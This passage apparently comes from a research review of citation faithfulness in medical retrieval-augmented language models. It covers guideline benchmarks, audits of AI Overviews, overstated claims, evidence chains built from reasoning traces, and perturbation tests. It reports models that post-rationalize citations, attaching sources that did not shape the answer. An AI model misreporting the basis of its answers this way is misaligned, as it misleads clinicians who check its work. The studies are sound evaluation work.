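GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and got a much better result for retrieval. The models answered 50 questions about the German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity, with and without five passages from the guideline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each answer with a reference answer drawn from the guideline, with no indication of which answers had used retrieval.

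The judge flagged hallucinations in 42% of answers without retrieval and 4% of answers with it. Hallucinations included made-up specifics and contradictions of the reference answer or established knowledge. With retrieval, accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The three weaker models gained between 0.72 and 0.94 points, while DeepSeek gained 0.36 and GPT-5 gained 0.30, neither statistically significant.

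Newer models only partly explain the contrast with Kim and colleagues. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (2025), a test on American neurology guidelines, GPT-4o answered correctly 60% of the time without retrieval and 87% when it could search the guideline documents. This is the same model that lost accuracy when it searched a large medical library.

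The quality of the search probably matters more. Vollmer and colleagues' search returned the right part of the guideline in its top five passages for 92% of the reference sections, whereas Kim and colleagues' 16 passages covered a third of the necessary statements. A single guideline is far easier to search than PubMed and Wikipedia together. Vollmer and colleagues also wrote their questions from the guideline, so it always contained an answer, but a collection may not contain one for a doctor's own question.

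Neither guideline test measured whether the cited sources supported each claim. Vollmer and colleagues did calculate "citation groundedness" from their search logs, and it rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. They point out that the starting value had to be 0%, because a model without passages has none to cite. The increase shows that answers cited places in the retrieved text, which is a form of traceability.

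Vollmer and colleagues' human ratings were unreliable. Software removed the citations before three surgeons scored the answers, but the surgeons were still right 98.5% of the time about which answers had used retrieval. Their average accuracy score for one retrieval system also rose from 3.80 to 4.78 between two rounds of rating. Vollmer and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the logs, and then to the judge's hallucination flags. They concede that the judge's agreement with the surgeons doesn't prove that the judge is free of the surgeons' bias.

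### Audits of tools that the public uses

SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) was an early large audit of medical citations. It used a language model to check the web sources that other models cited for medical questions. Half or more of the responses were not fully supported, according to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Peng and Feng report that this remained a problem for models with retrieval, even when their links worked. The figure is for whole responses, so a response with one unsupported statement among ten counts as not fully supported.

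In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited a tool with a far larger audience, Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries written by Google's Gemini model that appear above the ordinary search results. In September 2026, they submitted 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic questions with physician-written grading criteria. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them.

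A classifier called HallOumi labelled 47.1% of 12,175 cited statements as supported by the pages they cited. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67% to be supported, while HallOumi labelled 54% as supported. After correcting for this difference, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the 12,175 statements (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

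Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Citation recall counts these as unsupported, which lowers the supported share to about 40%. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), although the pattern was weaker among short questions that resemble ordinary searches.

Clinicians tend to rate specialised tools more favourably. In *Promise or Precaution* (2026), 11 clinicians in six countries judged about 88% of OpenEvidence's results to be completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave it 75% for argument and evidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), OpenEvidence scored higher than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on source quality and verifiability in an analysis limited to OpenEvidence users. Those users may be inclined to like it, and a verifiability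 rating can't replace a count of the claims that the cited papers support.

### Quotes that support only part of a claim

When a citation links to a long page, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked models to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. They tested 14 models on 222 questions drawn from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Software checked whether each quote appeared in the guideline, and a model judge decided whether the quotes alone supported the claim.

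Most models copied text accurately but chose too little of it as evidence. The table covers six of the 14 models and gives percentages of each model's claims. The last column adds partly supported claims where the judge could find the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the model received.

| Model | Has an accurate quote | Quotes fully support the claim | Full support in quotes or sections |
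|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Nearly all the shortfall in the stronger models came from quotes that supported only part of a claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote it cited gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

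The Claude models wrote more long sentences, which contain more for a quote to support. This explains only part of the gap, because GPT-5.4 also did better among sentences of similar length. Support improved for most models when Zhang and colleagues explicitly told them that the quotes had to cover every point.

The last column also shows how much a support rate depends on the amount of text the judge may read. Claude Opus 5 scores 37% when the judge sees only the quotes and 85% when the judge sees the sections. Agnoli and colleagues compared statements with whole web pages, so we can't rank the two systems by comparing their 56.7% with Zhang and colleagues' 37.1%.

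### Claims that are stronger than their sources

A missing detail is fairly easy to spot once someone compares the claim with the quote. It is harder to notice that a claim covers the same ground as its source but puts the point too strongly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, call this citation laundering and built a test for it named ForceBench. They distinguish five ways in which a claim can outrun its passage:

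- **Relation:** the passage reports an association, and the claim asserts a cause.
- **Modality:** "may help" becomes "will help".
- **Scope:** a trial in children with prolonged seizures becomes evidence about patients in general.
- **Time:** a dated finding or a prediction becomes a current fact.
- **Number:** a range of 1.5 to 2.0 for the number of people each Ebola patient infects becomes exactly 2.0.

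A system could easily make the scope error with the apixaban label. It might claim that patients aged 80 or over should take 2.5 mg twice daily, and cite the passage with the three criteria. The drug, age and dose all match, but the passage requires patients to meet a second criterion. Under that claim, an 85-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has normal kidney function would get half the recommended dose.

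The main ForceBench results come from 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, which supports one of them, while the other is slightly too strong. A good judge should give the supported claim the higher score. Wang and colleagues count a violation whenever it doesn't:

violation rate = pairs in which the overstated claim scores at least as high / all pairs

Four models served as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. The violation rate was 47.2% with a generic prompt about whether the passage supported the claim. It fell to 24.5% with a prompt explicitly about whether the passage justified the strength of the claim.

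Wang and colleagues chose passages in which such errors were possible, and their examples come from several fields besides medicine. The rates therefore measure how judges perform on difficult pairs, not how often medical answers overstate their sources.

### Why automated judges miss overstatement

The two claims in a pair have the same passage, the same subject and almost the same wording, so a judge that mainly checks whether the claim and passage are about the same subject will accept both. Under the generic prompt, the judges did best when the altered claim presented an association as a cause, which usually changes the verb. They had more trouble with numbers, dates and expressions of uncertainty, where the only error may be a missing "about" or "may".

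Coarse scoring also hides some differences. Under the generic prompt, the judge chose between full, partial and no support, scored as 1, 0.5 and 0. If a judge labels both claims "fully supported", they tie, and a tie counts as a violation. The 47.2% violation rate therefore includes many cases where the judge may have had no way to express a small preference. A crude program that counted the words shared by claim and passage had a violation rate of only 32.8%, probably in part because its finer scale produces fewer ties.

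The wording of the prompt also matters. Wang and colleagues tested whether their explicit prompt worked only because it listed the five types of error. When they removed the list but kept the instruction to judge strength, the failure rate was again 24.5%. With irrelevant criteria, it was 50.9%. Much of the failure under generic prompts therefore comes from not defining support strictly enough. But about a quarter of the pairs still failed under the stricter prompts, which suggests that better instructions won't be sufficient.

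A model judge may also fill gaps in a passage with facts it learned in training. Wang and colleagues told their human annotators to ignore whether a claim was true and consider only what the passage justified. A judge that has learned the same medical facts as the model it is checking could fail to do this, particularly when a claim goes beyond the passage but happens to be correct.

Checking a judge against human annotators can easily miss these weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed closely with two annotators on 70 cases (Cohen's kappa was 0.86 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But most of the faults in their data were missing details. For Claude Opus 5, the judge recorded 347 missing details, 40 claims that overstated the strength of a recommendation, 9 that widened its scope and 5 that turned an association into a cause. A judge could therefore miss most overstatements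 and still agree with people on nearly every case. These counts also come from the judge, so they may be too low for the errors that judges are worst at detecting.

### Supported answers that are wrong

*Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model Outputs* (Harada, 2026) proposes scoring each answer separately for support and correctness. It labels an answer "citation veneer" if the source appears to support it but the content is wrong or lacks a necessary qualification. An average support score would count such an answer as a success.

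Harada tested the scheme on 120 invented questions with scripted answers. In a condition meant to imitate hurried work, 93.3% of the answers had supporting evidence, 73.3% were correct and 25.8% had the veneer mark. In a further check of 12 public health questions, eight answers in the same condition had the mark. No language model wrote the answers in the main test, and Harada assigned all the labels alone, so these rates don't measure how common the problem is in practice.

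The scheme also depends on a loose idea of support. Harada took each correct answer directly from the evidence sentence, so that sentence could not strictly support an answer that contradicted the correct one. The mark makes most sense for incomplete answers and for sources that are outdated or don't fit the patient. For example, the apixaban label's dosing passage supports 2.5 mg for someone whose clotting disorder rules the drug out.

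Agnoli and colleagues found almost no link between how well the cited sources supported Google's overviews and how correct the overviews were. GPT-4.1 graded each overview against the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness. The correlation between that grade and the share of supported statements was 0.01, and 0.06 among short questions. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. Errors by the classifier and the grader would weaken any real correlation, but they can't easily explain why overviews without citations did about as well.

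Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the web pages may be outdated or differ from medical consensus, that Gemini may rely more on its parametric memory than on the pages, or that it may write the answer first and find citations afterwards. They say researchers would have to compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval to tell these explanations apart.

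## How is a model's reasoning turned into an evidence chain that clinicians can review?

A support check shows whether each claim is supported, but a doctor also needs to see how the claims lead to the recommended dose. A reasoning trace may contain that argument, but it mixes patient details, recalled rules, arithmetic and discarded ideas in loose prose. Developers can convert the trace into an evidence chain, a structured record that links the conclusion to separate claims, and those claims to source passages and patient data. Some systems instead build the chain from the finished answer or the retrieved evidence.

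### Seven steps from trace to chain

Suppose a model writes this trace for the 82-year-old who needs apixaban:

> The usual dose is 5 mg twice daily. Creatinine is 1.1, so the kidneys are fine and 5 mg looks right. But the patient is 82 and weighs 58 kg, which meets two of the three criteria for a lower dose. The dose should be 2.5 mg twice daily.

A full conversion has seven steps:

1. Split the trace into claims that a reader can check one at a time. "The patient is 82 and weighs 58 kg" becomes two claims.
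2. Label each claim as a patient fact, a guideline rule, a calculation or a judgement. The label determines what can count as evidence for it.
3. Link patient facts to dated entries in the record, rules to passages in an identified version of a source, and calculations to the claims they use.
4. Check that each passage or entry supports its claim, using the entailment test described earlier, and have software redo the arithmetic.
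5. Grade the evidence behind each rule, for example with the letter that the guideline itself assigns.
6. Mark conflicts between sources, and gaps where a claim has no source.
7. Display the conclusion with its claims, links that open at the exact passage, and any failed checks.

For the apixaban patient, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Type | Source | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
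| The patient has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation | Patient fact | Cardiology note, dated | Supported |
| The patient is 82 | Patient fact | Date of birth in the record | Supported |
| The patient weighs 58 kg | Patient fact | Latest weight entry, dated | Supported, if the entry is recent |
| Serum creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL | Patient fact | Latest laboratory result, dated | Supported |
| Patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation who meet at least two of three criteria take 2.5 mg twice daily | Guideline rule | Eliquis label, April 2025, section 2.1, atrial fibrillation passage | Supported by the FDA-approved label |
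| The patient meets two criteria: 82 ≥ 80 and 58 ≤ 60, but 1.1 < 1.5 | Calculation | The rule and three patient facts | Correct when recomputed |
| The patient takes no interacting drugs | Patient fact | Current medication list | Supported, if the list is complete |
| The patient does not have triple-positive antiphospholipid syndrome | Patient fact | None | Gap: the record contains no test result |
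| The patient should take 2.5 mg twice daily | Judgement | All the claims above | Follows, if the doctor can close the gap |

Separating the calculation from the facts makes it easy to see what the dose depends on. For example, a weight gain of 3 kg would raise the dose to 5 mg.

### Checking an answer fact by fact

Some systems apply the splitting, linking and checking steps to a finished answer. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, did this for questions about cancer treatment. GPT-4o first answers from seven guideline passages, then splits its answer into atomic facts, the smallest statements that a reader can verify separately. A typical answer contained seven atomic facts. For each fact, the software retrieves seven guideline passages, and the model labels the fact true or false.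 The model rewrites the facts it labelled false and checks them again, for up to three rounds, then rewrites the whole answer to include the corrections.

The user's question also counts as a source, because no guideline will include the fact that a particular patient is 82. Otherwise, the checker would reject every patient fact. But this means the system checks those facts against what the user typed, not against the patient's record.

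The checker was precise but missed many errors. On 60 test questions about prostate and breast cancer, every fact it marked false was false, but it found only 47% of the false facts. In 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists agree on treatment, it found 46%. Corrections improved half of the tumour board answers and made 7.5% of them worse. The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% given in the abstract comes from Google's medical model MedGemma on the 50 questions the researchers used to choose their prompts. With GPT-4o, the rate was between 25% and 50% on the three sets of cancer questions.

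Finding the right passage to display was also difficult. With the best of three methods, a model ranked the correct guideline passage first for 75% of facts and in its top three for 91.9%. A display with one link per fact would therefore send the reader to the wrong passage about a quarter of the time.

Vladika and colleagues found that running a new search for each fact made the checks more accurate. But as with other citations added after an answer is written, the passage cited for an accepted fact may not have helped produce it. If the checker rejects a fact, the model rewrites it with the new passages in its prompt, so they could well influence the new wording. In the test set, 88% of answers had no rejected facts, so for most answers the new passages could only confirm what the model had already written.

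### Checking claims against the patient's record

VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues described in *NEJM AI* in 2025, checks care documents written by language models against the patient's electronic health record. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) reports that VeriFact's verdicts agreed with clinicians' 92.7% of the time. A check of this kind could confirm the apixaban patient's weight of 58 kg, but it would need the drug label to confirm the 60 kg threshold.

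As with the judges of support, a high agreement rate can hide missed errors. In one test by Vladika and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 correctly judged 90% of facts but missed more than half of the false ones.

In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the patient's record earlier, to decide what to retrieve. Their system, Healink, answers patients' questions after they have gone home. It combines an emergency check, a memory of the patient's history, an evidence search and clinician review. The memory component confirms who the patient is and rewrites the question to include details from the record. Healink then searches the patient's own history and the records of similar patients.

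Before it ranks similar patients, Healink excludes anyone with a different type of diagnosis or at a different stage of development. It scores the rest on symptoms, treatments and results at follow-up. A filter like this could prevent one of the errors in the apixaban example. A patient who takes 2.5 mg to prevent recurrent clots has a different diagnosis, so the software would exclude that case even if its wording were similar.

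Guan and colleagues describe the result as a "white-box evidence chain", in which a reader can audit the evidence for every clinical claim. Their main automated scores instead measure how completely Healink answers a question. On 400 real questions, GPT-4-turbo counted how many points from a physician's reply also appeared in Healink's answer. Healink scored 7.33 out of 10 when it ran on DeepSeek-Chat v3.2, compared with 5.87 for that model alone. This suggests that the patient's history makes answers more complete. It is not evidence that the chain is sound, because an answer could get the same score with every link broken.

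### DeepRare: explaining a diagnosis after reaching it

A diagnosis is harder to put into an evidence chain than a dose, because it usually involves weighing many findings. DeepRare takes a patient's symptoms, with genetic data if available, and returns a ranked list of rare diseases with reasons and references. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in February 2026) describes how it works.

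DeepRare searches medical databases, the web and a bank of earlier cases. Its main model proposes diseases, searches for information about each one, and uses the results to confirm or reject them. If it rejects them all, it starts again with a wider search. Once a list of diseases has passed this review, the model writes a rationale with links, and software removes any links that don't work.

The searches come before the final list, so the evidence could have influenced the diagnosis. But the rationale is written after the decision, and it may omit the evidence that moved a disease up or down the list. The main model also receives only a smaller model's summary of each web page, while the link opens the full page, so a doctor could read an exception that the summary left out.

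Ten physicians reviewed DeepRare's references for 180 cases, with three physicians for each case. They marked a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis, and the average accuracy was 95.4%. The paper's abstract reports this figure as expert agreement with DeepRare's "reasoning chains", although the task didn't include rating the steps between the references and the diagnosis.

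A reference could evidently pass even if the diagnosis was wrong. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57% of cases in wider tests, which would be hard to reconcile with the 95.4% figure for references if every wrong diagnosis disqualified its references. Zhao and colleagues do report that some references failed because a wrong diagnosis had led the system to irrelevant sources, while others failed because the system had made up a plausible web address. The software that removes broken links would catch a made-up address that was dead, but not one that opened the wrong page.

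The figure in DeepRare's own paper is 95.4%, from 180 cases. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) gives a slightly different figure, 95.2% for 50 complex cases, and cites a paper on another system, MedAgent-Pro. In its table of systems, one of the two references for DeepRare is to an unrelated model of visual attention with the same name.

Zhao and colleagues' analysis of failures shows how little a check of the references would reveal. Specialists classified 200 cases in which the correct disease was not among the top five:

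| Type of failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Sound logic, but wrong weight given to the findings | 41.0% |
| Confusion with a disease that has very similar symptoms | 38.5% |
| Choice of a different but related disease | 15.5% |
| Factual error in the reasoning | 2.5% |
| Error in linking the evidence | 2.5% |

In some cases, DeepRare gave too much weight to a positive antibody test that occurs in many conditions, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which was far more specific. Each finding could have had an accurate source, but the error was in how DeepRare weighed them against each other, and a chain usually has no passage to cite for that judgement. The apixaban chain is easier to review because the label states exactly how to combine the criteria.

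### HEG-TKG: linking the facts in advance

Ahmed and colleagues link facts to sources before anyone asks a question. Their system, HEG-TKG, uses a knowledge graph, a network of short statements such as "corticosteroids delay the loss of walking in Duchenne muscular dystrophy". The graph covers six rare diseases of the nerves and muscles. Language models extracted most of the statements from abstracts in PubMed, the US database of biomedical papers. Each extracted statement comes with a quotation from the abstract and a PubMed identifier (PMID), which identifies the paper. The researchers added facts from reference works such as GeneReviews. The graph contains 6,316 links between concepts, drawn from 987 papers, and 1,280 milestones that record when symptoms or complications usually appear.

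For each question, software retrieves the relevant statements and GPT-4.1 writes an answer from them, with instructions to keep their identifiers. Each statement also has a grade: gold if a curated source contains it, silver if two models extracted it or two papers support it, and bronze if one model extracted it and one paper supports it. In the tests, 89% of the retrieved statements were bronze.

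These grades measure confidence that the graph is right about a statement, and a statement can earn silver if two models extract it from the same small study. Yet the answers present gold, silver and bronze as high, moderate and low certainty on GRADE, a scale for the strength of medical evidence. A finding from a large trial could therefore appear as low-certainty evidence because only one of the models extracted it.

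#### Asking models for identifiers

The tests used 36 clinical scenarios about three pairs of diseases that doctors can easily confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. A neuromuscular specialist refined 22 of them. Four models first answered without documents or any instruction to cite. Between them they gave two PMIDs, both for papers in unrelated fields. The researchers then told three models to cite a PMID for every claim, again without giving them documents:

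| Model | PMIDs given | Relevant field | Unrelated field | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

More than 90% of these identifiers would pass a test of whether the links open, because they belong to real papers. Even the best figure, 15.3%, overstates how often the cited papers support the claims, because software judged relevance by keywords and didn't compare each paper with the claim.

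#### Comparing three kinds of input

In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 answered all 36 scenarios in three ways: without documents, with ten ordinary text passages, and with statements from the graph. The passages came from largely the same sources as the graph. Coverage of the expected clinical points was similar, at 74% without documents, 69% with passages and 72% with the graph. In the graph answers, 37% of claims had a PMID beside them, compared with none in the other answers.

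Ahmed and colleagues conclude that traceability requires graph structure and not just access to documents. Their experiment can't show this, because they gave the model passages with no PMIDs to copy and told it to name its sources in phrases such as "per GeneReviews". A fair comparison would have put a PMID on each passage, much as ordinary RAG systems number their passages.

The paper's main measure, the "provenance gap", has a separate flaw. For each scenario, the gap is

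gap = max(*C* − *T* × *r*, 0)

where *C* is the share of expected clinical points that the answer covers, *T* is the share of claims with a verifiable citation, and *r* is a weight for how reliable the citations are. A smaller gap is supposed to be better. When an answer has no citations, *T* is zero and the gap equals *C*, so leaving out clinical points improves the score. That is why the answers from passages had a smaller gap (0.688) than those written without documents (0.743). The graph's gap was 0.366.

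### Is every HEG-TKG claim verifiable?

Ahmed and colleagues put HEG-TKG's verifiability at 100%, even though 63% of its claims have no identifier beside them. They argue that a clinician can still trace those claims because the system stores a list of all the evidence the model received for each question. The list is a useful log of what entered the prompt, but it doesn't make each claim traceable, because nothing in it connects a sentence to a particular entry. A doctor who wanted the source of one sentence would have to search the list. The paper gives an average of 181 graph links per scenario, although its total of 26,139 across 36 scenarios works out at 726.

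Some claims may have no source in the list. The instructions told the model to add its own clinical expertise where the graph was incomplete and to mark these additions with words like "Clinically". In two scenarios, the answers contained no claims with a PMID, and the model noted that evidence was lacking. Such labels are valuable in an evidence chain because they make the gaps visible, but they also show that not every claim came from the graph.

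The audit of support also looks weaker in detail. GPT-4.1, which had also written the answers, compared 200 cited claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. It rated 53% of the claims as entailed by the abstract, 46% as neither entailed nor contradicted, and 1% as contradicted. The paper's own abstract reports this as 99% "claim-support agreement", which counts every claim that the source did not contradict.

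The 46% in the middle includes clear failures. HEG-TKG cited a gold-graded paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye muscles for a claim about recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome, a different disease. A neurologist had already flagged this citation as an error. In one of the two contradictions, the answer correctly said that Guillain-Barré syndrome reaches its worst point within two to four weeks, but it cited a review of CIDP, a related disease whose symptoms develop over at least eight weeks.

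The full papers may support more claims than their abstracts do, which matters most for claims graded gold. In the audit, the cited abstracts entailed none of the seven gold claims, 36% of the silver claims and 67% of the bronze ones. Five of the seven gold claims cited the same guideline, whose abstract mostly outlines what the document covers. A doctor who follows the PMID sees the abstract first, so the claims with the best grade may be the hardest to confirm quickly.

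We can estimate the citation recall of the graph answers by combining the two results. If 37% of claims have an identifier and the linked abstract entails 53% of those, then about 20% of all claims have direct support from their linked abstract. This figure is rough because the audit balanced its sample across diseases and grades and limited how often each paper appeared.

#### What the neurologists and the model judges rated

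Three neurologists rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which system had produced them. They rated HEG-TKG's answers 1.65, 1.30 (based on only 11 answers) and 0.67 points higher on verifiability than answers written without documents. The smallest difference came from a trainee, who marked HEG-TKG down for citing facts that specialists know by heart. Ratings of how safe an answer would be for a non-specialist to follow were 0.03 to 0.57 points higher, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

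The neurologists did not see the answers written from passages, so their ratings cannot show whether a graph works better than ordinary RAG. They found answers with identifiers easier to verify than answers without any, but the identifiers would also have made it easy to guess which system had written an answer.

Three language models also rated all the answers for verifiability, and gave similar average scores to the answers based on the graph (4.59), those based on the passages (4.58) and those written without documents (4.34). The researchers then gave the models a report on which PMIDs existed and what the papers were about. The average scores for the two sets of answers without identifiers fell below 1.5, while the graph answers averaged 4.65. A model that checks links in an evidence chain therefore needs the results of looking them up, or it may give high scores to text that only looks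 well referenced.

#### False statements in the evidence

In a final test, Ahmed and colleagues inserted 15 false statements into the evidence that HEG-TKG gave the model. The answer remained correct in 12 cases (80%), mixed true and false information in one, and repeated the false statement in two. Both errors concerned treatment. One answer said corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although they are standard care. The other recommended corticosteroids as the first treatment for Guillain-Barré syndrome and dismissed immunoglobulin, which is effective.

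Ahmed and colleagues count all 15 errors as detectable because a clinician could trace each one to its cited source. This figure reflects what the system records and doesn't measure how many errors clinicians would notice in practice.

The 80% is reassuring about safety, but it weakens the claim that the stored evidence accounts for the answer, because in those 12 cases the model received a false statement and did not follow it. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the model's parametric memory, although correct statements elsewhere in the evidence may have outweighed the false one. Either way, the list, like any log of the prompt, can't show which statements the model relied on.

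### What the conversion can change

The evidence chain for the apixaban patient is a better argument than the trace it came from. In the trace, the model first settled on 5 mg because the creatinine was normal. The chain leaves that step out, links the rule to the label, and covers interacting drugs and antiphospholipid syndrome, which are not in the trace. These changes help a doctor decide on the dose. But a doctor who takes the chain as a record of the model's reasoning will wrongly believe that the model checked for interactions, and won't learn that it nearly chose 5 mg.

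Converting a trace into an evidence chain can also hide a serious error by replacing it with a valid justification. Suppose the trace shows that the first model reduced the dose correctly, but only because it treated a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL as a sign of kidney failure. If a second model then searched the label for support, it would find the age and weight criteria and could write a correct chain from them. The doctor would approve it without seeing the mistake. The first model might then prescribe half the recommended dose to a 65-year-old who weighs 80 kg and has the same creatinine.

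Real systems make changes of this kind by design. Vladika and colleagues' fact-checker rewrites false statements, so the final answer may no longer show what the model got wrong. DeepRare's software removes broken links from the rationale. This saves doctors from following links that don't work, but a made-up link is also a reason to doubt the claim beside it, and once the link is removed, the claim merely looks uncited.

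Developers could preserve more of this information by storing the original trace with the chain, marking each claim as copied, reworded or added, and listing the steps that the conversion dropped. The trace might still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, but the doctor could see what the conversion had changed. For the apixaban patient, the doctor would see the abandoned 5 mg dose listed as a dropped step and the claims about interacting drugs and antiphospholipid syndrome marked as added.

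## How can we test whether a model used the source it cites?

An evidence chain can link a dose to the right passage even if that passage had no effect on the dose. In a perturbation test, researchers check for an effect by changing the passage, running the model again with everything else the same, and seeing whether the answer or the citation changes. The test needs no access to the model's inner workings, although some versions use the probabilities the model assigns to words.

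### Three changes to the evidence

Suppose a system recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban twice daily for the 82-year-old patient and cites the label's passage on atrial fibrillation. A tester could delete that passage, lower its weight threshold from 60 kg to 50 kg, or add an irrelevant passage to the prompt.

| Change | A model that works from the passage | A model that answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
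| Delete the cited passage | Changes the dose or reports too little evidence | Keeps 2.5 mg and cites another passage, or none |
| Lower the threshold to 50 kg | Changes the dose to 5 mg | Keeps 2.5 mg |
| Add an irrelevant passage that contains "2.5 mg twice daily" | Keeps the dose and the citation | Keeps the dose but may cite the new passage |

Real models don't always fit these predictions, so testers need comparisons. For example, raising the threshold to 65 kg should not change the dose, because a patient who weighs 58 kg still meets two criteria. If the model switches to 5 mg after that edit as well, it is not applying the rule in the passage. Many systems also choose words partly at random, so their answers to the same prompt can vary. Testers can account for this by repeating each run many times or making the model always choose the most probable next word.

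### Planting an answer's words in another passage

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues published the test that later work builds on. They left the cited passage unchanged and added misleading words to a different one. They reasoned that irrelevant additions shouldn't change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same.

The researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, along with five Wikipedia passages for each question. After the model answered, they appended a short fragment that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to another passage. They then ran the model again to see whether it cited the altered passage.

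| Passage that received the fragment | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The original fragment reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the rates cover only those cases. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common. The rates for relevant passages may be much higher partly because of their subject matter, since a few words about penguins look more like evidence in an article about penguins than in one about tax law.

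### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

These rates show how often the model cited the altered passage, but it might have cited some of those passages without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control in which they ran the same prompt with nothing planted. They call the difference the attributable rate:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

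Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller, openly available model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one example, they asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

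For passages the search had returned but the model had not cited, the attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three question sets use Wikipedia and the last uses other web pages. The control rate here is zero by design, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt. This model always chose the most probable next word, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim.

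The control completely changes the result for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. Suppose one sentence of an answer cites passage 1 for the apixaban dose, and another cites passage 2 for apixaban being an anticoagulant. A tester copies words from the dose sentence into passage 2, runs the model again and counts a success if the new answer cites passage 2 anywhere. The tester would count a success even without planting anything, because the sentence about anticoagulants already cites passage 2.

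Khan and Bhuyan found raw rates of 79% to 90% when they counted this way. They had chosen passages that the answer already cited, so the control rate was 100%, which made the attributable rate negative on all four datasets. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence whose words they had planted, the control rate fell almost to zero and the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%.

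This casts doubt on the 55% that Wallat and colleagues report for the same kind of passage, since they had no such control. They did confirm that the fragment reappeared in the new answer, but this is a weak check. Khan and Bhuyan found that their four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, because the model had already written them in its first answer. If the 55% includes citations attached to other statements, much of it could have occurred without any planting.

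The 57% for uncited passages is harder to explain away, though it is four times the 14.0% that Khan and Bhuyan found on Natural Questions. The two studies used different models and citation formats. Command R+ can cite several passages for one fragment, so it could cite an altered passage alongside the original. In Khan and Bhuyan's format, the model had to cite the altered passage in place of the original.

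Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None of the agents cited clearly more faithfully than the original model. Their rates on Natural Questions were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the original, and R-Search did 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so a smaller improvement is possible. The agents had learned to run their own searches but were given five fixed passages in this test, so they may cite differently when they search for themselves.

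The result is not surprising, because an agent that finds the right answer and cites the wrong passage loses no reward.

### What a moved citation shows

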